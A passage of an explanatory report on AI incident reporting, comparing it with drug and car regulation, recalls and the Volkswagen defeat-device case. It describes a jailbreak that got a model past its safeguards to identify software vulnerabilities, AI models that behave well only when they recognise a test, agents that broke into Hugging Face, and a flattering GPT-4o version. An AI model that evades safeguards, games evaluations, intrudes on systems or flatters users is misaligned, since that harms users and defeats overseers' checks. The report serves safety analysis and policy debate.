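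Suppose a million companies each use a copy of one model to approve invoices, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of paying a large fraudulent bill. The table compares independent failures with failures that all depend on one shared trigger, such as a particular date.

| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| A typical day | 0, 1 or 2 failures | No failures |
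| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| Failures on the day the trigger occurs | Not applicable | 1,000,000 |

A reporting system would collect its first cases within days if failures were independent, but if they shared a trigger, it would collect none for an average of 2,700 years and then a million at once. Real AI systems lie in between, because companies give their copies different work. But the average risk, which regulators estimate for drugs, is the same in both columns.

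People can also deliberately search for a jailbreak, a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, and then reuse it or post it online. A failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary conversations can then occur whenever an attacker wants it to. By contrast, understanding the clotting syndrome doesn't enable anyone to give it to a stranger.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could learn it. The criteria do not include how often the failure occurs in normal use.

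The jailbreak behind Fable 5's withdrawal came from Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Its new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, which would be an excellent result against accidents. Against a person who keeps trying, it is less impressive. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

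1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and that it monitors for misuse of the model.

Disproportionality and observed-to-expected ratios are of little use here, because a single report of a working trigger is enough to act on. Computer security companies already invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward, and repair each one as it arrives. Dai and colleagues observe that the people running these schemes rarely look for patterns across reports, which is a weakness if the aim is to find out how a model treats ordinary users. Jailbreak reports also need to be kept secret, whereas the FDA now publishes drug reports in real time. An agency that did the same with jailbreaks would give them to people who could misuse them.

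### Harms that must not happen once

American regulators used the first 15 cases of the clotting syndrome to warn doctors and protect later recipients. Every reporting system depends on early victims, and most people accept this because those victims are few and the product does a lot of good.

That reasoning breaks down if one failure could kill a million people. Suppose a model has answered a trillion requests without ever helping someone to start an epidemic. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as three in a trillion. At that rate, the chance of at least one such case in the next trillion requests is

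1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

A clean record of any length therefore gives little assurance about the next stretch of the same length. This matters little for a skin rash, because doctors can treat the first patients and the manufacturer can change the label, but an epidemic leaves no opportunity for that kind of correction.

Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulators mostly know where to look. Regulators have measured liver damage for decades, and the list of things that commonly go wrong with a new drug is manageable. For advanced AI, the list may be incomplete. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" from the writer Nassim Taleb for the belief that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. Stress tests of American banks before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell expect "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke an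 AI model into misbehaving, to have the same bias towards what the testers have already imagined.

They also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. They say a serious assessment has to consider how people would respond as the danger developed.

Milder failures may give some warning of a catastrophe. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what more capable agents might do, with worse consequences. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes referring cases to regulators by severity rather than number, so that one grave incident outweighs many trivial ones. The EMA applies a similar principle with its list of medical events whose reports reviewers always read. But some catastrophes may happen without a milder failure first.

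The alternative is to stop a dangerous model before release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For drugs, a regulator makes that decision, and it requires the tests and can refuse the product. Even a regulator's refusal would protect people less with AI, because a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug, as Carpenter and Ezell put it, sits on a shelf.

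### What AI makes easier

In some ways AI companies are much better placed to investigate failures than drug or car companies. They can read the whole conversation in which a failure occurred, whereas a drug regulator may receive a form without the patient's age. An engineer can also run the same conversation through the same model 10,000 times, change one instruction, and run it again, but doctors can rarely reproduce a suspected drug injury. These tests can show fairly conclusively what caused the reply, though not whether the reply did any harm.

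However, American drug companies have to keep their records for ten years, while Anthropic requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5. Anthropic says that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. If it deletes the data after a month, nobody will be able to replay the conversation behind a programming error that an engineer finds two years later.

AI's largest advantage over drugs and cars is that it can be recalled quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off the model for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that access had ended for all customers.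 Anthropic described this as recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Carmakers still had millions of Takata inflators to replace more than 12 years after the first recall.

Fable 5 also shows the drawback of easy recalls. Anthropic withdrew the model but argued that the evidence, a narrow jailbreak with no known victim, did not justify a withdrawal, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but users lost the model for 19 days over a technique that, according to the company's tests, revealed no capabilities that other models lacked. Regulators need stronger evidence when they can remove a product with one letter, because the expense of a recall no longer makes them hesitate.

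None of this applies to models that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people can run it on their own computers. The developer receives no logs and cannot force anyone to install a repaired version. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them, but that technology works only if the company running the model cooperates. People can also remove a downloaded model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

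Carmakers can mail recall notices because cars have identification numbers and traceable owners, but a downloaded AI model has neither, and its users can copy it. A regulator that learned of a dangerous flaw in a model could warn people and ask websites to stop offering it, but existing copies would keep working.

### Volkswagen's test software

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. This seems to set them apart from a pill or an airbag, but not from cars, some of which have done the same. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that since the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly caught manufacturers using "defeat devices", parts or software that switch off pollution controls outside the laboratory.

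Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests was the most famous. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice, which explains that the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test procedure, the car turned its pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that aggravate asthma and other lung diseases.

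The EPA's routine checks did not reveal this. Manufacturers tested their own cars after production, and the agency tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. The software could recognise both test procedures.

The discovery came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean in real use. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and up and down hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests.

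| | Laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | Below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | Below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The third car was a BMW.

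The engineers had ruled out several innocent explanations. A scan had found no faults in any of the cars, and none had driven far enough for its pollution controls to wear out. Engines usually pollute more when cold, but these were already warm. The BMW mostly met the limit on the same roads, so a diesel could meet it. Thompson and colleagues had tested only three cars, so they drew no wider conclusions, and they did not accuse anyone of cheating.

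Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and told regulators that a voluntary recall would fix it. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded a fuller explanation, it admitted that the cars had a defeat device, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The case covered about 482,000 cars in the United States.

No reporting system based on injuries would have found the high diesel emissions. The cars were safe for their owners, a child with asthma has no way to trace exhaust to a particular engine, and the resulting deaths would not have looked unusual to a doctor. The ICCT cites an estimate of 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024 from suspiciously high diesel emissions across many manufacturers. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from modelling, not identified patients.

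Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now test cars on the road. AI developers have a rough equivalent when they replay real conversations, which models seldom mistake for tests. But behavior that changes under test is harder to detect in AI, for two reasons. First, Volkswagen's software recognized tests from a few measurements that engineers could list, while a language model may react to anything in the text. Second, Volkswagen's employees installed the software deliberately, so regulators could get a confession. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a model could learn to behave well under test as a by-product of its training, in which case nobody at the company may know.

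Carmakers can also repair defects by software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over their driver-assistance system and sent the repair over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. That inquiry, like Volkswagen's first explanation, is a reason to check a quick software repair before trusting it. An AI company's advantage is mainly one of degree, because it can update a hosted model for everyone at once without any owner having to accept the update.

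### What the history suggests about market pressure

People who want compulsory reporting for AI can argue from this history that market pressure does not reliably expose rare harms. A buyer cannot see a harm that affects one user in a million, so a company neither gains customers by preventing it nor loses them by ignoring it. A few companies even hide the harm, as Takata did with its test data and Volkswagen did with its software. Governments made reporting compulsory because market pressure was not enough, which fits the timing of the 1938 drug law and the TREAD Act, both passed after disasters.

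The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies have weaker reasons to follow the rules than drug companies do. A drug company cannot sell anything without approval, while a rich technology company can treat fines as a routine expense. According to Carpenter and Ezell, even a successful drug company needs to keep the regulator's trust for its next application, because drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products.

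That incentive weakens once a product is on sale, because the regulator has much less to withhold. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study those drugs after approval.

Carpenter and Ezell cite Thierer, a libertarian critic of licensing, for the view that self-regulation, liability in the courts and professional duties of care could govern AI. They do not reject this view, but they note that in many industries these pressures on sellers exist alongside approval by a regulator.

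Liability can be severe. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016, or about $30,000 for each of the 482,000 cars, and $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties the following year. Sums that large are hard to treat as routine business expenses. Lawsuits can also expose defects that regulators miss, as one did with GM's ignition switch.

But liability deters a company only in proportion to its chance of being caught. If Volkswagen's managers had estimated that chance at one in ten, the expected cost of the settlement would have been about $3,000 per car. Victims of a rare harm seldom know they have a case, and a family that never sees a chatbot conversation cannot sue over the advice in it.

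Concern for their reputation makes companies act quickly when the public can see the problem. In July 2026 Meta removed an AI feature from Instagram after criticism spread on social media (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes other companies doing the same within days of a launch. OpenAI likewise withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, whose fault affected nearly everyone.

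A one-in-a-million harm puts much less pressure on a company's reputation than a common one. If a chatbot with 850 million users seriously harmed 850 of them, and each victim's story reached 1,000 other users, only one user in 1,000 would hear of any case. The press can spread a story much further, but it chooses stories for their drama. Toyota's reputation suffered over a possible electronic fault that NASA's engineers could not find, while rofecoxib sold well for years. A company that cares only about its reputation will therefore work hardest to prevent the failures most likely to attract press coverage.

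Insurers are in a better position than buyers because they see claims from many customers. An insurer that covered thousands of businesses using the same model might notice that their losses were unusually high, and could charge more or demand changes. But like regulators, it could not connect a claim for a lost payment to AI unless someone had traced the mistake to the model.

Companies often recall products voluntarily, which is the best evidence that market pressure makes them act on harms, but it is hard to separate these decisions from the law. Merck chose to withdraw rofecoxib, and Honda and Toyota recalled 1.6 million vehicles in November 2026 before any known rupture. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could be another example. However, Yacobucci notes that carmakers often recall vehicles voluntarily once the EPA has started enforcement, and the agency can order a recall if they refuse.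 Honda and Toyota acted on a kind of testing that became common only after NHTSA's order against Takata.

Nobody can tell from the famous cases how many sellers hide defects, because companies that quietly repair a fault or successfully hide one don't become scandals. But several large companies with valuable brands and a great deal to lose in court did hide defects for years. Market pressure on AI companies may be enough for harms that users can see. For rare harms, buyers, insurers and lawyers need somebody to collect the cases first, and a company has little reason to publish them unless its competitors must do so too.
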